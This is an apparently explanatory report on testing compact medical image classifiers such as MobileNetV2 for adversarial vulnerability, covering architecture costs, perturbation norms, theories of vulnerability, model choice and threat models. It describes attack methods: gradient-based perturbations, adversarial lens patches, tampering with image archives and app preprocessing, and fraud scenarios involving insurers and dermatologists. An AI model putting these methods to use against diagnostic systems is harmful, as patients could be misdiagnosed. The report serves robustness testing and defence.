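# Testing compact medical image classifiers for adversarial vulnerability

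## Compact diagnostic networks and adversarial perturbations

A compact medical image classifier is a neural network small enough to run on the phone, camera or microscope that takes the picture. It takes an image of skin, an X-ray or a blood smear and outputs a score for each possible diagnosis. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image that an attacker computes to make the network give the wrong diagnosis, although a clinician would read the image as before. Adversarial testing measures how often such changes succeed and how large they have to be. These tests often use MobileNetV2, which Google researchers designed for phones in 2018.

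### Fine-tuning and edge deployment

Labelled medical images are scarce, and training a deep network from scratch takes many examples. Developers therefore fine-tune a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, usually from ImageNet (over a million pictures in 1,000 classes). They replace the final layer, which scores those classes, with a new one that has one output per diagnosis, then resume training on the medical images. The network's existing filters for edges, textures and simple shapes are also useful on tissue, so they only need adjusting. Some developers retrain every weight, while others freeze the early layers and train the rest.

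Saber, Emara and colleagues (2025), in *A novel approach for breast cancer detection*, applied this method to breast ultrasound with MobileNetV2. They smoothed each scan with a median filter, resized it to 224×224 pixels, scaled the pixel values to the range 0–1, and added rotated, flipped and blurred copies to enlarge the training set. They carried over the ImageNet weights for all but the last three layers, then trained the network to classify scans as normal, benign or malignant. The preparation steps matter to a tester as much as the network does, because filtering and resizing can remove a change made to the original scan before it reaches the first layer.

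Edge deployment means running the finished model on the device instead of sending the image to a server. *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (Xu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) lists its advantages: answers arrive faster, patient images stay on site, large uploads are unnecessary, and the service keeps working when the internet connection fails. However, memory, computation and energy are strictly limited. All three limits apply to the portable malaria microscopes considered in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026). That paper cites benchmarks in which transformers, a newer and usually more computationally demanding kind of image network, ran up to 41 times slower than convolutional networks on edge hardware. Many developers also quantize the model, storing its numbers as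 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point values.

### How MobileNetV2 saves computation

A convolutional network holds an image as a stack of grids called channels: red, green and blue at the input, dozens or hundreds deeper in. Each layer slides a small window of weights, typically 3×3, across the grids. In a standard layer every output channel has its own filter for every input channel, so for a grid of height h and width w, a k×k window, and c_in input and c_out output channels, the layer needs

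h × w × c_in × c_out × k² multiplications.

Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *MobileNetV2*, use a depthwise separable convolution instead, which splits the work in two. A depthwise step runs one 3×3 filter over each channel on its own. A pointwise step then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution, which is just a weighted sum across channels at each position. The cost falls to

h × w × c_in × (k² + c_out).

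For a 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 56×56 grid, the standard form needs 56 × 56 × 64 × 64 × 9, or about 115.6 million, multiplications. The separable form needs 56 × 56 × 64 × (9 + 64), or about 14.7 million, which is 7.9 times fewer. With more output channels, the ratio approaches 9. The two forms are not equivalent, since the separable one has far fewer weights, but Sandler and colleagues report that accuracy drops only slightly.

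The second idea concerns how these layers fit together. A residual block is a short run of layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. As *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes it, the ordinary three-layer version compresses the channels, filters them and expands them again. MobileNetV2 reverses the order, hence the name "inverted residual": expand, filter, compress. A depthwise step cannot create new channels, so it benefits from having many to work on, and it is cheap enough to afford them. Here is the arithmetic for one block from the network, with 24 channels in and out on a 56×56 grid and the usual expansion factor of 6:

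| Step | Channels | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 expansion | 24 → 144 | 10.8 million |
| 3×3 depthwise filter | 144 → 144 | 4.1 million |
| 1×1 projection | 144 → 24 | 10.8 million |
| Whole block | 24 → 24 | 25.7 million |

A standard 3×3 convolution on the 144 expanded channels would need about 585 million multiply-adds. The shortcut connects the block's 24-channel ends, which also saves memory because software can compute the 144-channel middle in slices and discard each slice after use. Sandler and colleagues calculate that the largest set of values MobileNetV2 must hold at once takes 400 kilobytes, compared with 1,600 for its predecessor, MobileNetV1.

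MobileNetV2 also has a linear bottleneck, which means that the final, compressing step of each block omits the non-linear function that ends most layers. That function is ReLU6, which sets negative values to zero and caps the rest at 6. Zeroing is harmless when many channels carry overlapping information, but in a thin layer it can erase information that no other channel holds. Sandler and colleagues illustrate this by mapping a two-dimensional spiral into n dimensions at random, applying ReLU (the same function without the cap) and mapping the result back. When n is 2 or 3, parts of the spiral collapse onto each other, but with 15 to 30 dimensions the information survives. They also found that putting the non-linearity back into the bottleneck reduced accuracy.

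The full network consists of one ordinary convolution, a stack of these blocks (19 according to the paper's text, 17 according to its layer table), a 1×1 convolution that produces 1,280 channels, an averaging step and the final classifier. At 224×224 input, it has 3.4 million parameters and needs about 300 million multiply-adds per image. It scored 72.0% on ImageNet and took 75 milliseconds on one core of a Google Pixel 1 phone. The weights take up about 13.6 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. A three-class diagnostic version has roughly 2.1 million parameters, because its output layer needs fewer than 4,000, compared with 1.28 million for the original 1,000-class layer.

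### Perturbations, norms and ε

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x + δ for which the classifier's output f(x + δ) differs from its output f(x) on the original image, where the change δ is no larger than a limit ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The definition assumes that the change leaves the true diagnosis the same, so ε has to be small.

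Saying that a perturbation is "no larger than" some limit requires a measure of size, called a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines two standard ones. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the total change but lets the attacker distribute it unevenly across the image. Neither norm matches human perception well.

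Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2/255 lets every value change by up to two grey levels. Papers often give ε as a bare decimal, which can mislead. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses ε = 0.007 in the best-known illustration of an attack, against the ImageNet network GoogLeNet. Because of how GoogLeNet rescales its input, 0.007 corresponds to one grey level, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it would be nearly two.

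Perturbation budgets in different norms must be converted before they can be compared. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, multiply the ℓ∞ budget by the square root of the number of inputs to get an ℓ2 budget of similar average size per pixel. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, so an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 becomes an ℓ2 budget of about 3.04. The two budgets still allow different perturbations, because an ℓ2 budget of 3.04 is also enough to change nine colour values from black to full brightness while leaving the rest unchanged.

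The attacker's access matters as much as the budget. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients (a gradient measures how fast, and in which direction, an output changes as each input changes). A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or perturbations computed on another network. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks, and their results can differ enormously. One malaria classifier that Hasan and colleagues tested fell to 0% accuracy under a white-box attack but kept 81% when the perturbations came from a different model.

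### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they are too linear, whereas earlier researchers had attributed the vulnerability to extreme non-linearity. Their argument starts with a model that has no hidden layers.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes input i by δᵢ, the score moves by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. No δᵢ may exceed ε in size, so the best the attacker can do is raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. Every term then pushes the same way, and the total shift is

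ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), or ε times the number of inputs times the mean absolute weight.

A MobileNetV2-sized image has 150,528 inputs. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 2/255, the attack shifts the score by about 1.18. If a logistic function converts the score to a probability of malignancy, a lesion scoring 0.5 has a probability of 62%. The attack lowers the score to −0.68 and the probability to 34%, without changing any colour value by more than two grey levels.

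Random noise of the same size barely changes the output. If all weights are 0.001 in size and each input moves up or down by two grey levels at random, the terms mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.003, nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift. A classifier that handles sensor noise well may therefore still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues ran a similar test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. Networks trained with random noise of the same size added to the images had similar error rates, 86.2% and 90.4% depending on the noise.

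For a deep network, the attack uses the gradient in place of the weights, shifting each input value by ε in the direction that raises the network's error. This method is exact for a linear model and approximate for any other. It fooled many kinds of model in the experiments in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which treats the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation. After training on such altered images, the same kind of digit network misclassified 17.9% of them instead of 89.4%.

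### Where the linear account stops

The sum above is correct. How much it explains about deep networks is a different question, and the objections are serious.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a classifier's score grows with the number of inputs, so the shift caused by a perturbation can grow too without becoming larger relative to the score. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, more than 50 times as many inputs, and fooling a linear classifier took about the same change per pixel as before. They also showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples by building a linear problem that has none. Half of each image is noise, and the other half is solid black or solid white, depending on the class. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so fooling it requires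 changing the solid half, which changes the image's true class.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues agree that vulnerability should rise with the number of inputs, but with its square root rather than in proportion to it, because standard practice makes the starting weights smaller as the number of inputs grows. Going from 96×96 to 224×224 input, the range over which Sandler and colleagues ran MobileNetV2, would then multiply vulnerability by about 2.3 instead of 5.4. Simon-Gabriel's group also found this growth in trained networks, though it faded under strong regularization (penalties that keep a model's responses small), which may partly explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no growth.

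*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) challenged the linear account more directly. Networks with ReLU layers are piecewise linear, and the paper gives a way to find every boundary between pieces along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. If the linear account were literally true, the line would stay within one piece, but it crossed many, and more than a line in a random direction did. Along the line, the gradient differed from its starting value by over 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack were also more linear than ordinary ones, which fits poorly with the thesis that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

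Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the starting gradient predicts the damage well. The two findings are probably compatible, because the starting gradient can still point in a direction that roughly increases the loss after most of the gradient's coordinates have changed. But a tester should not rely on a single step along the starting gradient when an attacker can recompute the gradient between steps.

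The linear account also does not explain why a trained network is sensitive in some directions and not in others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks learn faint patterns in images that predict the label but that a small perturbation can overwrite. This explanation is also incomplete, because *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies adversarial images that do not use such patterns and appear instead to exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

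A newer candidate explanation for adversarial vulnerability is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, raised and lowered the vulnerability of toy networks by changing the amount of superposition. In a ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, they showed only the reverse effect, that training for robustness appears to reduce superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the brittle patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues, which the network drops under robust training, leaving it fewer features to represent.

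Compact networks have less room to represent classes separately, so superposition could make them more vulnerable, but the evidence does not yet establish this. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when every class had its own dimension, and robust accuracy fell as more classes shared the same space. MobileNetV2 ends in 1,280 channels, far more than a handful of diagnoses would seem to need, but a network may use only a few of its dimensions. In a transformer with 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) cut the number that carried nearly all the variation from 29 to 6, and attacks followed the overlaps between classes much more closely. Stevinson and colleagues ran their image experiments on vision transformers and ResNet-50, not MobileNetV2, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it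 is necessary.

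## Choosing the model to test, and why it is often MobileNetV2

Anyone assessing a particular product has to attack the network inside it. Researchers studying compact medical classifiers in general need a representative network, and they often choose MobileNetV2. They state or imply five reasons for this choice: phones and portable devices run it, the main software libraries supply trained weights for it, attacks on it take little computation, it contrasts with large networks such as ResNet and DenseNet, and earlier papers used it. Each is a good reason for a different purpose, but only its use on devices bears directly on patients.

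### What each reason supports

Papers usually state that they chose MobileNetV2 because it suits devices with limited computing power. Saber and colleagues chose it for breast ultrasound because of its "suitability for potential deployment in resource-constrained healthcare settings". Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, go further and call MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, another compact network, the architectures of choice for edge vision, including embedded medical screening. A successful attack on MobileNetV2 is evidence about a given kind of device only if the device uses that network and the attacked model is a faithful copy of the device's own.

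Ready-made weights make MobileNetV2 convenient to use. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, loaded it from Torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Mukta's group used the Keras copy, and *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* uses a TensorFlow copy in its beginner's walk-through of a one-step gradient attack. Two laboratories that load the same file start from identical weights, so if their results disagree, the cause must be the data, the attack or the code. An attacker can also download the file and fine-tune a surrogate model from the same starting point as the developer. This makes MobileNetV2 a sensible target for a transfer attack, but it doesn't show that any clinic uses it.

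On a cloud CPU, Mukta and colleagues measured 390 milliseconds per prediction for MobileNetV2 and 844 for ResNet50. A ten-step attack on 500 images needs 5,000 forward passes, which would take about 33 minutes on MobileNetV2 and 70 on ResNet50, not counting the passes that compute gradients. A tester can use the time saved to run more attack steps or test more trained copies of the model, either of which makes the result more trustworthy. But ResNet18 can be nearly as fast as MobileNetV2. In the malaria comparison in *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026), MobileNetV2 took 1.35 milliseconds per image and ResNet18 took 1.42, although the ResNet18 file is five times larger.

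MobileNetV2 is hard to justify as the small network in a size comparison, because it can differ from the larger network in more than size. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (Filvantorkaman, Piri and colleagues, 2025) paired it with DenseNet121 to combine a light network with a deep one. That is fine for building a classifier, but it would confound an experiment on size, because the two networks also differ in how their layers connect and what kind of convolution they use. Mukta's group attributes a difference between MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 to the depthwise separable design, but acknowledges that the evidence comes from three networks and one kind of attack.

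Their image-quality figures raise a further doubt. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close an altered image is to the original, and higher is closer. At ε = 0.1 it was 26.28 decibels for MobileNetV2 and 20.19 for ResNet50. That six-decibel gap means the attack changed ResNet50's images about twice as much under the same stated budget. The most likely cause is that the two models scale their inputs differently. To isolate the effect of model size, a tester would do better to train MobileNetV2 at several widths on the same data and fix the budget in grey levels.

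Earlier tests of a model help only if the new test uses the same data, weights and attack budget. Medical tests of MobileNetV2 are also rarer than its popularity suggests. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* lists earlier medical attacks, including ones on VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50, which are all large models. Zarras et al. attacked MobileNetV2, but on images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects.

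### Networks in documented medical devices

The device argument can be checked against systems whose developers have published what they run.

| System | Status | Network | Input (pixels) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI, 2020 version | Product | MobileNet for image quality, two Inception-V3 networks for diagnosis | 512×512 | Not given |
| MediosHI 3.0 | Product | Not given | Not given | About 5 s |
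| Filariasis microscopy | Prototype | MobileNetV2 inside a detector | 640×640 | 0.61–1.4 s |
| Chagas microscopy | Prototype | MobileNetV2 inside a detector | 640×640 | 0.35 s |
| MalariaNet | Prototype of the classifier only | Custom network, 8-bit weights | 128×128 | 0.82 s |

Medios AI is the clearest example of a product. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, using a smartphone-based camera. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy (SMART)* (Sosale, Aravind and colleagues, 2020) tested it offline on an iPhone 6 with images from 900 people in Bangalore. Medios AI detected 93% of cases serious enough to refer and correctly cleared 92.5% of the other patients. The manufacturer, Remidio (2023), later announced European approval, and BioSpectrum India's *Remidio secures CE marking for dual offline ophthalmic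 AI devices* (2025) reported approval of a newer version that also detects glaucoma.

The 2020 version uses a MobileNet only to decide whether a photograph is good enough to use. Two much larger Inception-V3 networks make the diagnosis. One receives the photograph with enhanced contrast and the other without, and a linear classifier merges their outputs. The software refers a patient if any image is positive. An attacker would therefore have to flip every positive image of a patient to hide disease, but only one negative image to cause a false alarm. Attacking a MobileNetV2 on its own doesn't measure how hard either would be.

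Even this description may be out of date. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested MediosHI 3.0 in Liberia. Among 1,198 participants with usable images, it flagged 10 of the 11 who needed referral. They specify the software version and confirm that nobody retrained it during the study, but they don't name the network in their description of the AI system, so a tester can't assume that it still uses the 2020 design.

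Some smartphone microscopy systems use MobileNetV2. *Edge Artificial Intelligence (AI) for real-time automatic quantification of filariasis* (Lin, Dacal and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone attached to an ordinary microscope with a 3D-printed adapter, which uses MobileNetV2 to find parasitic worm larvae in blood. The quantized model takes up about 13 megabytes, and the pilot covered 18 samples. *Artificial intelligence algorithm for real-time detection and counting of Trypanosoma cruzi parasites* (Lin, Solano and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Chagas disease, piloted on three blood smears. It found 96.4% of the parasites in the recorded images, but about a third of its detections were false.

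In both systems, MobileNetV2 supplies the features for a detector, which draws a box around each parasite and counts the boxes. An attacker could erase boxes, add them or change the species label. The usual attack success rate, which is the share of images whose single label changes, would miss most of these changes.

A saliva test for ovulation, described in the review *Smartphone-based platforms implementing microfluidic detection with image-based artificial intelligence*, is probably the closest match to what researchers usually attack. It uses a MobileNet to classify whole images and is intended to run the analysis on the phone. The same review notes that phone-based health platforms typically send their images to a server, which doesn't need a compact network. *MalariaNet*, by contrast, runs on a microcontroller, a far weaker chip than a phone's. Only its classification stage has been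 built and measured, and the camera and the rest of the instrument are a design concept.

Some medical devices use MobileNet models, but mostly to check image quality or as part of a detector. This gives some support for testing a plain 224×224 MobileNetV2 classifier, but less than if devices commonly used one. A report should therefore describe the classifier as a plausible device design, unless it identifies a device that works the same way.

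### Newer compact networks

MobileNetV2 is eight years old. Google released MobileNetV3 in 2019, designed partly through an automated search for models that run fast on phone processors, and MobileNetV4 in 2024, designed for a wider range of mobile chips. EfficientNet keeps MobileNetV2's basic block and, like MobileNetV3, adds squeeze-and-excitation, a small side branch that strengthens some channels and weakens others. Compact vision transformers drop most or all of the convolutions.

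A claim about phone models in 2026 should include at least one of the newer MobileNets. MobileNetV3 already appears in medical comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a malaria study, found it the most robust to Gaussian noise, although even the mildest noise cut its accuracy to 96% on images it had first classified correctly. This result is a reason to include MobileNetV3 in a malaria test, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform under attack, because random noise does not imitate attacks.

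Testing EfficientNetB0 can show whether a weakness in MobileNetV2 extends to other networks built from depthwise separable convolutions. The larger EfficientNet-B2 makes sense where the device has memory to spare, but accuracy alone may not justify it. In *Towards Transparent Diagnostics*, EfficientNet-B2 reached 97.00% accuracy and MobileNetV2 reached 96.85%, but the EfficientNet-B2 file was more than three times as large. All five networks in that comparison, including one of 532 megabytes, had accuracies within about a third of a percentage point of each other.

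Choosing a compact transformer requires more caution. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) attacked three of them, plus a simpler attention-based network, on seven small medical image sets. Each network had under a million parameters, fewer than MobileNetV2. But a low parameter count doesn't guarantee speed, and Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero state that they did not measure running time, memory or energy use. Some transformers run slowly on edge hardware, so a tester should choose one when somebody has shown that it works on the intended device.

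For parasite-counting apps, the realistic alternative is another detector. In the Chagas study, YOLOv8-Small matched the MobileNetV2 detector's time of 350 milliseconds on the same phone, although its file was four times larger. MobileNetV2 is still worth testing alongside any of these models as a common reference, provided that every network gets the same data, training and budget.

### Choices that decide whether a result carries over

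Two tests of "MobileNetV2" can have little in common except the model's name. The most important difference is usually in the data, especially whether images from the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set. Cells from one blood smear share a stain, a microscope and a camera setting, so a network can score well on smears it saw in training without learning much about the disease. The effect on robustness is less certain, but test images that closely resemble training images are probably harder to attack than images from a new patient, which would make the model look safer than it is.

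This problem is common in the literature on mobile diagnosis. *EMFE* (2026) notes that two earlier malaria studies aimed at phones do not report an evaluation grouped by patient. One of them reports 97–98% accuracy from a two-megabyte INT8 model. The stratified cross-validation that Filvantorkaman and colleagues used for brain scans keeps the mix of tumour types equal across the folds, but does not by itself keep each patient's scans in the same fold.

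Splitting by slide may not be enough either. In the filariasis study, every smear came from a different person, so separating the smears also separated the patients. The Chagas study also split its human data by smear, but all nine smears of spinal fluid came from one patient. Eight went into training and the ninth into validation, so the 85.3% precision on spinal fluid was measured on a patient whose other smears the network had trained on.

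Input size affects the attack as well as the accuracy. A 512×512 colour image, the size Medios used, has 786,432 input values, just over five times as many as a 224×224 image. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' disputed rule that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values, a model using the larger image would be about 2.3 times as vulnerable. It is best to test at the size the device uses and to copy its cropping and resizing.

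The origin of the weights needs recording for the same reason. The microscopy detectors started from weights trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Most diagnostic classifiers start from ImageNet weights, while Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained from scratch with 50 images per class. The input scale also needs recording. Keras's MobileNetV2 takes values from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is about 1.3 grey levels.

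The number of classes affects what counts as a successful attack. A stock ImageNet model chooses among 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of them dog breeds, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the prediction from one breed to another. A screening model with two outputs has only one possible error for each image, either a missed disease or a false positive. Mukta and colleagues attacked the stock 1,000-class model, so their success rates shouldn't be read as estimates for a two-class diagnostic model, even one fine-tuned from the same weights.

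Results also vary from one training run to the next. When the Chagas team trained their MobileNetV2 detector five times on different parts of the data, its recall (the share of parasites found) averaged 90.9% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, even without an attack. A difference of two or three points between networks trained once each is therefore weak evidence. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero repeated their training with five random seeds, which is a reasonable minimum for a small medical dataset. Mukta's group gives a 95% interval of 88.0% to 93.1% for attack success on MobileNetV2 at their smallest budget, but that interval covers only the choice of 500 images, so the result for a retrained network could fall outside it.

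Finally, a tester should check what "edge" means in a paper's title, because many such papers attack the full-precision (FP32) model on a server. Mukta's group ran its experiments on Google's cloud notebooks with ImageNet weights, and its equipment list includes no phone or quantized model. The filariasis system, by contrast, runs a quantized file on the phone. Sosale and colleagues argue that moving Medios from a server to a phone does not reduce accuracy because the phone runs the same algorithm. But conversion for a phone can change the precision of the arithmetic, and adversarial tests measure sensitivity to small numerical changes. Unless a paper names the file format and the processor, its result applies to the model as trained, and the tester still has to repeat the attack on the model that ships.

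## Setting the attacker's access, goal and limits

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows about the classifier and can change. It comes before any attack because the test score can't be interpreted without it. The malaria classifier mentioned earlier scored 0% or 81% depending on the attacker's access.

*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example for a microcontroller with a camera. The attacker wants the network to output any wrong label. They have the device long enough to feed images into the wires between sensor and chip and see which output pin switches on, but not necessarily long enough to copy the firmware. They don't know the weights or architecture, and they see only the final label. They do know that the network uses 8-bit integers, and they have images similar to its training data. They can change each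 colour value by at most 8 grey levels.

Stating the assumptions lets readers challenge each one. The assumption about the supply of images favors the attacker most, because the experiment used 50,000 images from the network's own training set. At the sensor's top speed of 30 frames a second, feeding them in would take about 28 minutes, so "temporary" access means roughly half an hour alone with the device.

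### Points of attack between patient and result

An attacker could change a diagnostic image at several points. At each one, the tester should ask what access the attacker would need and whether that access would also allow an easier way to cause a wrong diagnosis.

| Point of attack | Access needed | Easier route to the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Object or lens | Presence when the user takes the picture | Photograph a different lesion or patient |
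| Sensor link | An opened device and a wired connection | Set the output pin directly |
| Storage or transfer | Permission to write to the image archive | Swap the image or edit the report |
| App preprocessing | A modified app on the phone in use | Change the diagnosis on the screen |

Attacks on the object or lens need no computer access at the moment of the attack. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, computed adversarial patches, which are visible patterns designed to work on any image at any position and angle. They tested the patches on three ResNet-50 classifiers, for diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma. Accuracy fell below 1% when they computed the patch on the target model itself, and below 10% when they computed it on a separately trained copy. With control patches made from real images that the model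 assigned most confidently to the wrong class, accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the picture explains little of the drop in accuracy.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an ophthalmologist could fix such a patch to the camera lens and make every patient test positive, but they added their own patches in software. A printed patch also has to work despite the effects of focus, lighting and the printer's colours, and one stuck to a lens would be badly out of focus. A tester who wants to claim a physical attack has to print the patch and photograph it with the device's own camera. Physical attacks are easier in medical photography than on self-driving cars because position and exposure vary less.

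An attacker at the sensor link bypasses the camera and supplies a digital image. This is a good way to study one's own device, but it makes less sense as an attack on someone else's, because a person who has wired into the circuit board could probably control the output too.

Hospital archives are a more familiar target. A picture archiving and communication system (PACS) stores scans and passes them between scanners, workstations and software. According to *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022), hackers have demonstrated break-ins both on site and over the internet. An attacker can't use this route if a phone classifies its own photograph immediately, but can if the app accepts saved pictures or a hospital later runs the classifier on archived ones.

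An attacker who can write to the image archive could replace a patient's scan with someone else's. Finlayson and colleagues note that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could catch the swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed image would pass that check, but it would fail one based on a hash that the camera stores when it takes the image. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if any pixel does. A patch on the lens would pass both checks, since it alters the image before the hash is computed and still leaves it matching the patient's earlier ones.

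The app's own preprocessing code crops, resizes and rescales images. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment that inserted malicious code into this step and compromised 81.56% of 320 apps built with ML Kit, Google's toolkit for phone AI. The method needed no knowledge of the model. But the victim has to run the altered app, and an attacker who can arrange that could also rewrite the displayed diagnosis or tamper with the model file. Another experiment in the same review hid a trigger-activated fault in the models of 54 of 116 apps. Preventing both attacks is a matter of app security, which a test of robust accuracy doesn't measure.

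Perturbing an image is useful to an attacker mainly when they can change the image but not the classifier's result, or when someone may later check the result against the image. Insurance claims can meet both conditions, since a clinician submits a photograph, the insurer's software classifies it, and an auditor may look at it afterwards.

### The case that the threat is real

Finlayson and his co-authors based their argument on financial incentives. Their 2018 paper cites a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could respond to such fraud by requiring a classifier to confirm each melanoma before paying for surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb images of harmless moles until the classifier labelled them melanoma, choosing borderline moles that an auditor would find hard to judge.

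If a regulator accepted a network's measurement of tumours on chest scans as evidence that a drug works, the company running the trial could perturb the scans taken after treatment. Insurers have the opposite incentive to clinicians. If a positive retinopathy result obliged them to pay for eye surgery, they could gain by turning mild positives negative. Attackers may also act for reasons other than greed. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who alters a patient's record to get an opioid prescription past an insurer's risk model because she is certain that the patient needs it.

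Much of this already happens without neural networks. The 2019 article describes upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one performed, and puts all medical fraud at $250 billion. It also describes a gray zone, in which every code submitted is true but the choice of codes changes the algorithm's decision. For example, insurers tend to reject the code for metabolic syndrome when the patient is obese, and the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to list the component diseases instead. Finlayson and colleagues see a visual equivalent in dermatology, where a doctor may hold the camera at any angle and a small rotation can fool a network.

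Outside medicine, people have already attacked image recognition for profit. MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition caused losses of over $77 million. The case shows that criminals will attack such a system when it controls payments, but it provides no evidence about changing a skin photograph by two grey levels.

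### The case that it is remote

The medical scenarios above are all hypothetical. The insurance and trial examples depend on institutions letting a classifier make the final decision, and the 2019 article acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of the article's authors worked, said that adversarial examples in general had not yet had a significant impact in the real world.

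Hospitals suffer frequent attacks of other kinds. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports at least 289 incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024, with ransomware behind an estimated 71% of those that disrupted care. In the United States, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in the sector in 2025. A criminal inside a hospital network can lock the archive and demand payment without knowing anything about the classifier.

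A fraudster who wants to invent a fracture for a lawsuit can also use an easier method, which is to generate the whole X-ray with AI. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists read 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose, only 41% spontaneously recognised that some images were artificial. After a warning, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. A generated X-ray would still have to pass any comparison with the patient's earlier scans, and a perturbed real scan has the advantage there.

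*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI stored in phones, adds that the phone's owner normally decides what the camera sees, so it is a strong assumption that an outsider can control the input. This is a good objection to a scenario in which a stranger wants to harm a patient, but it doesn't apply to the fraudulent dermatologist, who owns the phone.

A search for documented attacks on medical classifiers found one candidate. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), an anonymous web page, alleges that someone perturbed several hundred chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England. It names neither the trust nor the software vendor, and a search found no news coverage or official statement confirming the attack, so it should not be cited as a precedent. Healthcare in Europe quotes the security chair of a radiology informatics society saying that no published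 data exist on successful attacks of any kind against radiology departments. The lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence that no attacks have happened, because a successfully perturbed image looks normal and few hospitals would have a reason to check for one.

New motives may appear. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports the radiologist Renato Cuocolo's warning that attackers could in future extort hospitals by corrupting a small share of their data and selling the list of what is still genuine.

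On this evidence, the most credible attacker of a compact diagnostic app is a user who profits from a particular result. An intruder could perturb pixels to hurt patients, but has simpler ways to do so. Testing against such an intruder is still reasonable where missing a disease would be very harmful, as long as the report calls the scenario hypothetical.

### Models that leave the building

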